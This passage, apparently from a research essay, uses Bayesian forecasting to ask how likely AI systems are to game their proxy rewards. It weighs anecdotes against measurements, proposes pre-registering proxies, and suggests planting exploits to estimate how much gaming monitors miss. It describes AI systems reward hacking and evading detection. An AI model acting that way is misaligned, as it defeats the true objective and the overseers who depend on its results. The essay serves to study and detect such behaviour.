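The strongest reason to keep studying cases is that people need to know how much harm gaming does and when it starts, as well as how likely it is. In the example with H1 and H2, the three cases raised the forecast probability of gaming from 90.5 percent to 94.3 percent, which increases the expected loss by about 4 percent if the loss from gaming is a fixed amount. In the version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with exponential costs, learning how far the attributes can fall could change the expected loss by a factor of nearly 200. Cases can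 also show how early the harm begins. The model trained on legal questions lost accuracy within its first 45 training steps, and no theorem would have given that number without measurements.

The argument that theorems can replace collected cases is much more convincing for anecdotes than for measurements. If theory has raised the probability of H1 to 90 percent and gaming has been found in three paradigms, finding it in a fourth raises the forecast for a fifth only from 94.3 to 94.6 percent. Another anecdote from a paradigm already on the list adds even less. Measurements, however, can provide evidence about which conditions are common. Nobody could have deduced from the theorems how often the true reward would drop in Karwowski and colleagues' random environments, or how rarely choosing among the top-scoring answers would backfire in Gui and colleagues' tests of reward models.

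### Which new observations would help most

An observation is informative if its probability differs greatly between the competing hypotheses. Regular gaming in a new paradigm has a probability of 95 percent under H1 and 50 percent under H2, so observing it favours H1 by only 1.9 to 1. Observing a paradigm of strong optimizers that doesn't regularly game favours H2 by 10 to 1. If the forecast that the next paradigm will game starts at 90.5 percent, one more gaming paradigm would raise it to about 92.5 percent, while one that didn't game would cut it to about 71 percent.

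The most useful record would therefore include successes. Researchers could register each proxy before training, say how they will check whether the true objective was met, and publish the result either way. Without that check, they could mistake undetected gaming for success.

Other observations would supply the missing terms of the forecast more directly:

- **Gaming where the theorems don't apply.** Assistance games and systems trained with MONA violate some of the conditions on purpose, so their failures are evidence about P(G | not *C*). The systems have to be good enough at their tasks to have a real chance to game.
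- **The conditions themselves.** Where experimenters know the true objective, they can measure how errors vary with true value at extreme scores, or how far neglected attributes fall. Orzack and Sober argued that data can't test a prediction that all the competing models share, so the best experiments are those where the theorems predict different outcomes.
- **Prototypes with fewer shared causes.** Gaming in a new kind of system, with new designers and carefully checked environments, would be better evidence for H1 than gaming in another system with a familiar type of bug.

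Researchers could also estimate how much gaming they miss. Bovens and Hartmann analyse *calibration*, which means testing an unreliable instrument on items with known answers. An archaeologist might test a dating method on artefacts with dates chiselled into them. Similarly, experimenters could plant known exploits in training environments and count how many of the resulting cases their monitors catch. If the monitors caught 30 out of 100, the true number of unplanned cases would be roughly three times the number found, provided the planted cases were as hard to spot as the unplanned ones.
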